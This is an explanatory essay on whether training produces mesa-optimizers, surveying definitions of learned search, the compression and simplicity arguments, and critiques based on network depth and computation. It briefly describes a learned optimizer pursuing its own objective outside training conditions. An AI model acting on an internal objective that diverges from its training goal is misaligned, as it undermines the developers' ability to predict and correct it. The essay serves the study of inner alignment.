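# Why machine-learning training may produce models that are themselves optimizers

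## What a learned optimizer is

A learned optimizer is a machine-learning model that does its task by searching. It generates or narrows down possible outputs, plans or hypotheses and selects among them by some criterion. The training process that produces such a model is also an optimizer, because it searches among possible models for one that performs well. Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls the training process the "base optimizer" and the searching model a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below" that it uses as the opposite of "meta". Training could produce a mesa-optimizer without anyone programming the search or wanting it, but researchers disagree about whether ordinary training tends to do so.

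### What training fixes and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers choose a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and a procedure for lowering it, usually gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares gradient descent to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and stopping it. If J is the loss and θᵢ is one of the parameters, each step replaces θᵢ with θᵢ − ε ∂J/∂θᵢ, where ε is a small positive number called the learning rate. When ε is small enough, every step lowers the loss until the slope is zero, which may happen at only a local minimum. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting, training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss.

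The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs. In a simple case J = ½ Σ (yₖ − f(xₖ; θ))², where yₖ is the wanted answer to the training input xₖ and f(xₖ; θ) is the answer the network gives. Two networks that agree on every training input therefore have the same loss, whatever goes on inside them. (Engineers sometimes add a penalty on the parameters themselves, which can break the tie.)

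Suppose a network is trained to give driving directions between any two intersections in a city, with a loss that grows with every minute a route takes beyond the fastest one. The network could, in effect, store a table of routes. The table would be large, because *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mapped Manhattan as 4,580 intersections, which makes about 21 million pairs of start and destination. The network could instead use a set of heuristics, such as heading toward the destination whenever the street allows it and otherwise going round by the next avenue. Or it could search, using a map to extend partial routes outward from the start, adding up the minutes along each, and returning the quickest one that reaches the destination.

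The table, the heuristics and the search may all give the same directions on the training trips and get the same loss, but their directions can differ when something changes. If the city closes a bridge, the table still returns the route across it. The heuristics may find a way around, or may send the driver in circles near the bridge. The search returns the best remaining route if its map shows the closure.

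Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Some networks placed the numbers around a circle and added angles. Others, with the same training examples but slightly different settings or starting values, learned a less intuitive procedure that the researchers named the Pizza, and some ran several procedures side by side. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that architecture also affects the method, but it looks for a single abstract algorithm underlying the different methods, so how different two methods are depends partly on how abstractly they are described. Neither the clock method nor the Pizza is a search. The experiments show that a loss can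 leave the method open, but they don't measure how often training finds search.

### An internal search with an internal objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The table of routes fails this test even if every route in it is the fastest. Their own example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization itself, because the person who designed it did the optimizing. A set of heuristics also fails, since a heuristic maps features of a situation directly to a response without weighing alternatives.

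An objective here is the criterion an optimizer uses to select among options. The base objective is the loss or reward that drives training. The mesa-objective is the criterion inside a learned optimizer. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training, not one the programmers set. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish both from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from watching the system act. Any object has a behavioural objective, even if it is only to behave exactly as it does.

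In an interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger gave two reasons for looking inside the system. First, a model that searches and a bundle of heuristics can behave identically on every training example but very differently on new ones, so training behaviour cannot distinguish them. Second, judging how likely training is to produce an optimizer requires knowing how simple optimizers are and how easily gradient descent finds them, which both depend on their internal mechanisms. Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, so behaviour should be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed that it selects mostly on behaviour, but said that when several models behave alike in training, the result depends on the training process's other tendencies, which favour some internal structures over others.

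Hubinger illustrated the gap with OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. Their behaviour was clearly aimed at winning the game, but Hubinger guessed that they contained mostly heuristics that training had tuned for winning, with little search and no very coherent objective.

Nobody can apply a mechanistic definition without looking inside the system. When Filan asked how often trained networks are optimizers, Hubinger had "no idea" and guessed that most were not. Even looking inside can mislead. Filan described a badly written maze program in which a variable named for utility holds the length of the path, and a function named as a maximizer actually minimizes. The program finds short paths, and Hubinger answered that short paths are its objective. The objective is the criterion that actually governs the selection, so a researcher who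 could read only the labels would wrongly conclude that the program seeks long paths.

Behavioural definitions avoid this difficulty but have others. *Searching for Search* (2022) quotes one by Alex Flint, which defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed along the way. A driver and a city, considered as one system, fit this definition. But it is too broad when applied to the computation inside a network. An image classifier also narrows a huge range of pictures, layer by layer, to one label, and few people would call that optimization in the worrying sense.

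Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can be objective. One behavioural measure they examine counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that goal predicts its behaviour. But in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering aimlessly looks the same as one pursuing cheese. They also raise the problem of how broadly to define a goal, which affects mechanistic accounts too. Eating this piece of cheese, eating any cheese and staving off hunger are different goals that may lead to the same behaviour in every case anyone observes. This is a serious objection to claims about a system's exact objective. It seems weaker against claims that the system searches at all, because a researcher can alter an internal candidate, or its score, and see whether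 the choice changes.

### Selection and control, direct and amortised

Abram Demski objected that the 2019 definition covers only one of two things that people call optimization. His *Selection vs Control* (2019) describes a selection process as one that can try any option in its space, gets feedback on how good each one is, and is judged only on its final output. Gradient descent is a selection process because it can pass through any number of poor networks on the way to a good one, losing only computing time. A control process gets a single path through the world, where every action counts and changes what is possible next. A thermostat, for example, senses the temperature and corrects it without comparing possible futures.

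An ordinary thermostat also meets only half of the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues, since it represents a target temperature explicitly but does no search. Demski returned to this distinction in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, which treats an explicitly represented objective as a separate criterion and gives reasons to think it is the one that matters. A heat-seeking missile may go further than a thermostat by tracking its target with a simple world model, an internal representation it can use to predict what will happen, and still steer by formula. It would then count as a powerful controller but not as an optimizer under the 2019 definition.

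A chess program involves both selection and control. It is a controller because it has one chance at each move in a real game, but it chooses the move through a selection process that examines many possible continuations. Demski calls search inside a controller the best known way to build a very powerful one, and suspects that systems become agent-like somewhere before that point. Demski leaves open whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing the same one. For the question of what training builds, the distinction is useful mainly as a warning that when a model reliably steers toward an outcome, this is evidence of control, and search is only one possible explanation for it.

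In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge distinguishes optimizers by when they do the work of finding solutions. A direct optimizer, such as the searching route-finder, computes its answer afresh for each situation. An amortised optimizer learns a mapping from problems to solutions during training and afterwards simply applies it, as the table and the heuristics do. Collecting the solutions and learning the mapping takes a lot of work, but each later use takes little, so the initial work is spread over many uses, hence the name. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution there is, whereas an amortised one gets ever closer to the pattern of solutions in its data. If the data contain no route through the new tunnel, more computation will not produce one.

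Many strong systems combine direct and amortised optimization. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, learned which moves tend to be good and used those judgements to guide and shorten an explicit tree search, which its designers built in by hand. In Millidge's terms, the question about learned optimizers is whether training an amortised system will sometimes produce a direct optimizer inside it that no one designed, because solving some problems on the spot is the best way to get the right answer.

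### Why not to expect a separate module

As Hubinger and colleagues explained from the start, the term learned optimizer refers to the whole network and the algorithm it runs, not to a separate agent or planner inside it. In *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and co-authors compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics rather than searching a tree of continuations, but years of careful analysis shaped those heuristics, and their results approximate what analysis would give. Hobbhahn and co-authors expect networks to contain something similar, a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like steps and little that resembles a textbook algorithm.

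Their reason is mostly about space. A textbook search repeats one operation, while a standard network passes its input through a fixed series of layers with separate parameters, so it would have to learn the operation again in every layer that uses it. They therefore predicted that a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack under a weight limit) would not rediscover the standard exact methods, and that a language model that plays both chess and Go would use different internal circuits for each, even though the same tree search could handle both. One reader replied that a network with enough layers for the size of the knapsack might well learn the exact method, and Hobbhahn's side conceded that such a finding would change their view considerably.

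A search can also work without listing complete candidates one by one, which makes it harder to recognise. Anyone driving from Manhattan to Brooklyn has to cross the East River, so a planner can choose the crossing first and then solve two smaller problems. *Searching for Search* describes strong chess players doing much the same when they look for threats that any successful plan must deal with, or treat a familiar group of pawns as a single unit. A researcher who looked for full move sequences in a network that searches this way could find none and wrongly conclude that it wasn't searching.

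Optimization is therefore a matter of degree. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning one. Some threshold is still necessary, because too broad a reading would make the term meaningless. Hobbhahn and co-authors note that one could call a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a searcher merely because its attention layers scan many inputs and reweigh them. A reading can also be too narrow. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that the 2019 wording, taken literally, excludes humans, whose optimization is mostly implicit. The core of the definition has nonetheless stayed in use. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe search as considering many plans and picking the best by some evaluation.

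### A trained route-finder under each definition

In a real counterpart to the route-finder, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next turn in directions through Manhattan. The networks chose legal turns nearly all the time and often found good routes. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the outputs, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Performance also broke down when the researchers forced detours. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

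Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of one of these networks, which had learned from random walks, and found an accurate map. From its internal activations they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also found what they call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the current intersection to the destination. When they manually changed the direction it represented, the route followed the new direction over the next 12 moves. When they removed the compass, the turns stayed legal but the network rarely reached distant destinations. The bad routes came from interference between overlapping representations of intersections, which grew worse late in long rides when the goal was still far off. The earlier tests had therefore detected a real fragility, but the explanation drawn from them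 was wrong, which illustrates how little a network's outputs reveal about its mechanism.

Whether this network is an optimizer depends on the definition. The mechanisms that Beckmann and colleagues report raise the scores of legal turns and of turns toward the goal, one move at a time. None of them compares whole routes, so on this evidence the network does not meet the 2019 definition, even though it has a map and represents its destination. Demski would call it a controller, much like the missile, and Millidge would call it amortised. By Flint's behavioural standard, it optimizes fairly well under ordinary conditions and less well under interference. It reached its destination on 81% of trips much longer than those it had trained on, but made an illegal move on about a quarter of rides with forced detours. A capable system with a good world model therefore does not necessarily use search.

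### Why it matters, and why anyone expects it

Search matters here because a learned optimizer can competently pursue its own objective outside its training conditions, and that objective need not be the training loss. Suppose the searching route-finder was trained in a city where every street has the same speed limit. The shortest route there is also the fastest, so a network that minimizes distance scores as well as one that minimizes time. If the distance-minimizing network is moved to a region with motorways, it will still find short routes on roads it has never seen, where the table would fail, but it will choose them even when longer routes are faster.

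The argument that training will produce such models has three premises. First, programmers often solve hard problems by writing programs that search, which suggests that search is a natural form for capable programs. Second, training on tasks that require planning across many different situations favours models that can work out an answer on the spot. Third, much of the world, especially human behaviour, is well described as the result of optimization, so a model that predicts the world well may have to represent optimization and could end up performing it.

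## The argument from how programmers solve problems

Programmers often build a search into software that has to handle cases they cannot foresee. Real route planners work much like the searching route-finder imagined earlier. Databases search when a request combines many tables. Twelve tables can be joined one at a time in 12!, or about 479 million, different orders, some far slower than others, so a component called the query planner estimates how long various orders would take and picks one that looks fast. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, search for a good way to fit a program's variables into the processor's few fastest storage slots. Schedulers assign jobs to machines, constraint solvers fill in timetables, and chess engines compare lines of play. In each case, the programmer specifies what counts as a good answer and a procedure for finding one, and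 the program finds the answer when it runs.

When people write capable programs, those programs often work by searching for a solution. Gradient descent is also a way to find a program that does a task well, with the network's parameters in place of lines of code, so it may produce programs that search too.

We can observe that programmers write code that searches for solutions, and that training selects among possible networks by how well they perform. Inferring that training may also produce networks that search is an argument by analogy, and it holds only if whatever leads programmers to use search also operates in training. That isn't obvious, because programming and training work so differently. A programmer thinks of an algorithm, understands why it works and writes all of it, whereas gradient descent makes many small changes to the parameters.

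The observation covers only some tasks. Payroll software mostly follows fixed rules. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* gives multiplying large numbers as an example of a problem that needs no reasoning about consequences, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Programmers never found a hand-written method for recognising objects in photographs that worked nearly as well as a trained network, and Hubinger and colleagues think that such networks generally do no optimization of their own. The successful search programs therefore solve problems that people can state precisely enough to program, while engineers often use machine learning because they cannot state the problem that precisely.

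Extending the argument from programmers' use of search to training requires a reason why search would also suit gradient descent. The reason closest to programmers' own experience is that search programs are short.

### Why a search is a short program

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. The learned program receives the maze as input and must output a path from start to finish. It could store the path turn by turn or contain a general method for solving mazes. They compare these two options by description length, the number of bits needed to specify each.

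Suppose the path passes 400 junctions, each with a choice of left, right or straight on. Recording each choice takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the whole route takes about 634 bits. The general method could be breadth-first search, which visits every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on. It skips squares it has already visited and records how it reached each one. When it first reaches the finish, it has found a shortest path. A terse Python version fits in about 120 characters, or 960 bits at 8 bits per character. That length stays the same however many mazes the program has to solve.

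| Mazes with 400 junctions on the path | Stored routes | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 634 bits | 960 bits |
| 2 | 1,268 bits | 960 bits |
| 10 | 6,340 bits | 960 bits |
| 1,000 | 634,000 bits | 960 bits |

For one maze of this size, storing the route takes a shorter program than searching for it, but search is shorter for two or more. The table slightly understates the length of programs that store many routes, since they must also recognise which maze they have received. For a single maze, search is shorter only when the path passes more than about 600 junctions. Hubinger and colleagues conclude from this last case that if training favours short programs strongly enough, and the maze is long enough, training on one maze could produce a program that solves all mazes.

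Their compression argument generalises from this. Some tasks need very complicated behaviour, and training tends to favour less complicated models. A model that searches is a compressed version of the behaviour it produces, because it only has to encode a way of finding good actions, not the actions themselves. If it can also work out the important features of a situation as they come up, it can do without much of that stored knowledge too. Chess, Go and shogi have vast numbers of positions, but a tree search guided by heuristics does well in all of them. A network trained to classify random noise would gain nothing from search, since noise has no shared structure to exploit.

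However, a program can solve mazes without either search or stored routes. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get through any maze whose walls are all connected, and a program for this rule is about as short as one for breadth-first search. The rule never compares paths. It leads into dead ends, but the task Hubinger and colleagues describe requires only a path, not the shortest one. So a preference for short programs counts against memorising routes, but doesn't by itself favour search over a good rule. Search has the advantage when no short rule works well enough, for example when the maze contains loops and the task requires the shortest path.

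The count also depends on the language. The 960-bit figure is for a computer that already runs Python, so it leaves out the code that implements loops and lists. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard theoretical measure, is the length of the shortest program in a chosen language that produces a given result. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two. That amount hardly matters for behaviour that would take billions of bits to store, but it could easily exceed the difference between 634 and 960 bits.

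A network's parameters are an unusual programming language, in which a loop may have to be written again in every layer that uses it. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked in which languages optimizers are simple, and named the overall size of the parameters and the number of layers as two measures of simplicity that apply to networks. Hubinger said he didn't know, but guessed that writing a basic search into a network is not that hard if it has enough layers. He agreed that a preference for fewer layers would count against search.

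The 2019 paper was similarly cautious. It presented search as more plausible for a hypothetical training process that looks for the shortest source code, and as less clear for realistic ones. It also predicted that a penalty on description length would favour learned optimizers and a penalty on running time would disfavour them.

### What programmers economise on

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argues that programmers prefer short programs but gradient descent does not. He objects that Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, so a program counts as equally simple whether it runs for a millisecond or a billion years.

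Vendrov thinks the measure feels natural because it fits the way people write software. A programmer's hours usually cost far more than a computer's, so programmers favour code that is short and easy to analyse, and treat running time and memory as secondary. The shortest program that solves a problem exactly is usually some form of search with a simple objective. His extreme example is bogosort, a joke algorithm that shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs an average of 10!, or about 3.6 million, shuffles to sort ten different items.

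Training works under different constraints from programming. Vendrov roughly describes a network as a computation with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to get the best approximate answer within those limits. The network uses the same amount of computation and memory whatever its parameters are, so a program that is shorter to describe doesn't use less of either. Search uses steps and memory that could have gone into a better direct answer. Vendrov therefore thought training might well produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics, or something else for which people have no good intuitions.

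The maze shows how tight such a budget can be. Breadth-first search can handle all the squares at one distance in parallel, but it moves outward only one square per round, so a path through 400 junctions takes at least 400 rounds. A network with 50 sequential steps could not finish. Searching from both ends would still take at least 200 rounds. Another method finds which squares are within one step of each other, then two, then four, and so on. It needs only about 14 rounds for a maze of 10,000 squares, but it has to keep track of 100 million pairs of squares. Even at one bit per pair, that takes 12.5 megabytes, or 125 times the memory in Vendrov's picture. A larger network has a larger budget, but the designers of an ordinary network still fix the budget for a forward pass before any input arrives.

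Hubinger accepts that there is a trade-off between space and time, and in the AXRP interview he described a lookup table as large but fast and an optimizer as small but slow. A network with billions of parameters and a few dozen layers has a lot of space but little time, which seems to favour the table. Hubinger answered that a table would need an entry for every situation, including those that never came up in training, and that in a varied environment nobody could collect enough data to fill it. This argument is convincing against a bare table but weaker against heuristics, which also extend to new cases and take little time to run.

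Vendrov allowed for exceptions. Some domains have few regularities to exploit, such as mazes generated at random for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. No shortcut does well there, so search costs little or nothing compared with the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could decide the matter. (The mazes would still have to be small enough for the network to finish searching them.)

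Evolution is another special case because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections. Evolution was therefore under pressure to find compact instructions for building the brain. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly and has no such limit, as Hubinger and colleagues also noted, so the fact that evolution produced brains that plan is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appears. Vendrov thought future methods might bring the limit back, for instance if many separate computers trained one network over slow connections.

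His objection also applies only to search. Training might still produce what Demski calls controllers. Vendrov cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, as a very strong player that probably does not evaluate many possibilities before it acts.

### Subproblems and relaxed constraints

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought critics like Vendrov pictured search too narrowly, as a process that proposes complete plans and discards the bad ones. His post *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal or problem from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves or solves it. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery can plan for different goals. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan.

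He argued that people mostly find plans by working on constraints, like the driver to Brooklyn who picks a river crossing first. Someone who needs groceries this week may have plenty of shops to choose from but few free hours, so they check their calendar first. Frozen food has to go home at once, which favors a slot late in the day, and they can choose the shop after settling on a time.

A plan made up of ten decisions with ten options each has 10¹⁰ complete versions. If the decisions are independent, a planner can settle them one at a time with 100 evaluations. Real decisions interact, so the reduction is usually smaller, but the computation needed to check every whole plan is still a poor guide to how much a search needs. When a reader, Leon Lang, asked whether solving the constraints also involves trying out options, Wentworth agreed that this is fine for a small subproblem. He thinks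 most of the work is in breaking the large problem into small ones.

Efficient search also needs heuristics to guide it, and heuristics tend to be specialised. Wentworth's solution is for a general-purpose search to generate heuristics for each new task by problem relaxation. The search drops some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution as a guide to the original one. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls, which makes the shortest path to the finish a straight line.

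The route-finding algorithm A* can use this heuristic. It gives each partial route a score f = g + h, where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go, and always extends the partial route with the lowest score. With the walls removed, h is the straight-line distance. Removing walls never lengthens the best path, so h is never greater than the true remaining distance. The first complete route A* selects is therefore a shortest one. If a shorter route existed, some partial route along it would have a lower score than the complete route, and A* would have extended it first. The estimate saves search effort, and the same formula for h works for any start and finish.

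Wentworth thinks this last property is common, because heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For a person with little free time, finding a time first is a good way to plan a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. A system trained on many tasks in one environment could therefore reuse the same heuristics for most of them.

Search is also recursive. Once the driver to Brooklyn has chosen a crossing, the trip to it and the trip from it are also route-finding problems. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can call itself on each trip. Wentworth concluded that training on varied problems should favour a few general pieces, including a single retargetable search, over many specialised ones.

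### Where the exchange left the two sides

In comments on the post, Vendrov conceded that the existence of general ways to produce heuristics is a strong argument. He said it had moved him substantially toward expecting trained networks to contain algorithms like A*, despite the computation such algorithms require. He accepted the point about recursion only for recurrent networks, which, unlike transformers, apply the same parameters repeatedly.

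Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness. In Wentworth's version, the fewer parameters a policy needs, the more parameters are free to vary without changing it, so the policy takes up a larger share of all possible settings and training is more likely to land on it. Vendrov replied that gradient descent, with the usual penalty on large parameter values, favours networks with small parameter values, and these networks need not correspond to short programs. He added that if large networks contained short programs, engineers should be able to shrink OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice, he wrote, they managed about a factor of two before performance fell sharply.

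Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, doubted that the test was fair. He argued that a network has a lot of freedom if half of the ways to vary its parameters don't affect its behaviour, but that engineers may be unable to use this freedom by deleting individual parameters. He also offered mathematics suggesting that small parameters and short descriptions might be nearly the same thing. Vendrov said his view depended on whether the two exerted roughly the same pressure, so the disagreement is about what kind of simplicity gradient descent favours.

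Part of the dispute was over what counts as search. Vendrov measures search by the number of candidates evaluated, so a person who weighs a few dozen options and otherwise relies on analogy is not doing much of it. Wentworth counts all of that reasoning as search. But his definition also seems to admit Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard procedure that solves systems of linear equations directly and never considers a wrong answer. By the end of 2022, *Searching for Search* had conceded that "we don't even know what 'search' is". The definition matters because Wentworth's argument makes it more plausible that networks contain general problem-solving machinery, but some of that machinery might not weigh alternatives at all, and so would not make the network a learned optimizer in the 2019 sense.

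Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the systems people care about would contain a retargetable search. He considered this a very specific claim about how intelligence works. Because researchers know little about that, he thought the claim should start with a low probability, and he found the arguments for it too weak to raise it much. He also stressed efficiency, since a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might examine ten, or a million, but then its success would depend mostly on whatever proposes those plans.

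Wentworth answered with A* and relaxation, but he and Shah had different systems in mind. Shah was thinking of a model that is one large search for a single fixed goal. Because such a model never pursues any other goal, training would fill it with heuristics specific to that one, and nothing would keep the search general. A chess engine's judgements about which positions are winning, for example, would be little help in keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth meant a system that calls a search as a subroutine, with a new subproblem each time, so that retargeting is part of its normal operation. Shah agreed that this design was plausible and that his point about efficiency did not clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to the tasks they had trained on, with search in a minor role.

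Shah's question of what objective such a system would have is harder to answer. The subroutine pursues whatever goal the rest of the network gives it, and the rest of the network may work by heuristics. A network could therefore contain a real search and still have no single internal objective.

### Programmers with little time to spare

The original analogy draws on programmers who have plenty of computing time. Programmers whose code must run quickly are a better guide to training, and they often avoid search when the program runs. For example, an internet router may have to forward millions of packets a second. Many routers run a shortest-path search over a map of the network whenever a connection changes and store the results in a table, so each packet needs only a quick lookup. This is amortised optimization in Millidge's sense, and training a neural network can divide the work in the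 same way. By this analogy, trained models should rely on stored answers and heuristics wherever new inputs closely resemble old ones.

Chess programmers also work under time limits, yet they still use search. For endings with only a few pieces, their engines can look up the result in a complete table. Earlier in the game, there are too many positions to store and no known set of simple rules plays them well enough, so the engine uses its limited time to search the more promising continuations. The analogy therefore still gives some reason to expect training to produce search when situations are too varied to memorise, heuristics alone fall short, and the network has enough sequential steps to compare at least a few options. It suggests a small search that relies heavily on heuristics, much as Shah described. The limit on steps is also looser for a language model that writes out its reasoning,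 since every word it writes adds another forward pass.

This version of the argument depends little on brevity. Chess programmers keep the search because their engines play better with it, and the same reason applies to gradient descent, which selects directly for performance. But unlike a programmer, gradient descent cannot put in a whole algorithm at once. It can build a search only if the partial versions along the way already lower the loss, and a partial search may be no better than none.

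## Whether gradient descent favours and can find search

Gradient descent will produce a search only if something in training favours one and small steps can reach it. The compression argument gives a reason why training might favour search, but it assumes that training prefers short programs. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, lists three sources of a preference for simplicity. Engineers may penalise large parameters or make parts of a network share them. A network of limited size has to get as much performance as it can from its parameters, which rewards compressed policies. Networks also seem to lean toward simple functions even when nobody penalises complexity, and researchers have since measured this tendency in some detail.

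### How strongly networks prefer simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such lists. The researchers measured a function's complexity by how well its list compresses under a Lempel–Ziv method, the kind used in zip files. A function that always answers no gives 128 zeros, which compress to almost nothing, whereas a random list hardly compresses at all.

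The researchers then randomly set the parameters of an untrained network, with 10 layers of 40 units each, 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never appear twice. Instead, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and co-authors had reported a similar exponential bias toward simpler functions in 2018. They also found that in one common type of network, the bias hardly depended on how they drew the random parameters.

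The strength of the preference matters because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, and a preference of 2^−K cancels that growth, which leaves the network about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference in one type of network by drawing larger random parameters. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the network mostly computed those.

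Next they trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the test half. The network with the stronger preference did much better than the other when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Networks trained on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs showed a similar pattern.

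The results from random parameters also predicted fairly well which functions the trained networks computed. An earlier comparison by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and others, including Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimization, had found the same for many datasets and architectures. So in these small cases, most of the preference seems to come from the way parameters map to functions rather than from gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues think that other tendencies, which the training procedure itself introduces, probably explain much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4.

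Hubinger suggested on AXRP that longer training should strengthen the preference, because gradient descent can move on from the first solution that fits the data to simpler ones that fit equally well. But he noted that engineers generally don't train far past the point where the network first fits its data.

### What a simple function leaves open

These measurements treat two networks that give the same 128 answers as the same function, whatever happens inside them. If a function's list of answers compresses well, a short program for it exists, because a program can store the compressed list and unpack it. The network may still compute the function in a long and roundabout way.

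A short program can also produce a list that looks complex. A function with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million answers, and those answers could be the first million binary digits of π. A short program can calculate these digits, but a Lempel–Ziv method could barely compress them. A preference for functions that are simple by the Lempel–Ziv measure would therefore count against the π function.

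Even if training favours short programs, it would not necessarily favour search, since a rule such as keeping one hand on the wall of a maze can be just as short. The evidence on simplicity suggests that training tends to avoid memorising when a simple pattern fits the data, which supports part of the compression argument. But the network could produce that pattern with either a rule or a search, and which one it uses depends partly on how long each takes to run.

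### Time, depth and 810,000 lines of chess

Search takes time, which is why Hubinger called an optimizer small but slow and a lookup table large but fast. Looking up an entry in a well-designed table takes about as long whether the table has a thousand entries or a billion. Heuristics can reduce the number of options an optimizer has to compare, but Hubinger said it will probably still have to look at several.

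A neural network's running time depends mostly on its depth, because the units within a layer can all work at once, while each additional layer adds a sequential step. Hubinger and colleagues extended their prediction about penalties on running time to a "speculative conjecture" about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. They conjectured that a circuit that solves a problem with the fewest possible gates, or with the least possible depth, cannot be a mesa-optimizer.

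The intuition is that a search uses gates to evaluate candidates it then rejects, and a circuit with the results built in could omit those gates. The conjecture came without a proof, and for some problems it is hard to see how anyone could compute the results in advance. For example, all known efficient methods for deciding whether a path connects two points on an arbitrary map explore the map in some way. Whether the conjecture holds for such problems may depend on whether that exploration counts as optimization.

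Ordinary training does not select for the smallest or shallowest circuit. The number of layers is fixed in advance, so a network that needs only nine of its fifteen layers gains nothing by leaving the other six unused. Depth therefore limits how long a search can run, but training does not penalize extra steps within that limit.

Chess illustrates how much a network's depth limits search. If each position has 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play. A network with 15 layers that examined one line per layer would cover only 15 of them. To cover them all, it would have to examine 54,000 per layer.

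Parallel computation makes this less hopeless. Four layers could generate all the positions after one, two, three and four moves. A fifth could score the final positions, and four more could pass the best scores back to the first move, making nine layers in total. But if each round of generating positions took three layers instead of one, the total would be 17, two too many. The network would also have to hold all the final positions at once. At four bits for each of the 64 squares, a position takes 32 bytes, so 810,000 of them take about 26 megabytes, which is about 260 times the working memory in Vendrov's rough picture of a network.

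Pruning reduces both computation and memory. Chess programs commonly use alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined. In the best case, it cuts the 810,000 lines to 30² + 30² − 1 = 1,799. But it is hard to run in parallel, because the results for some lines determine which others it can skip. A cruder method follows only the three most promising moves in each position, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 lines and needs less than three kilobytes for the final positions. This search fits easily into a 15-layer network, but the quality of play depends heavily on the heuristic that picks the three moves, because the search never considers a winning move that the heuristic overlooks.

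### Whether small steps can reach a search

Even if a network can represent a search algorithm, gradient descent may not be able to find it. It needs a path through the space of possible networks along which performance improves more or less continuously. Hubinger and colleagues call this requirement reachability. Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, points out that optimization algorithms are complex enough that much of the algorithm might have to be in place before it brings any benefit.

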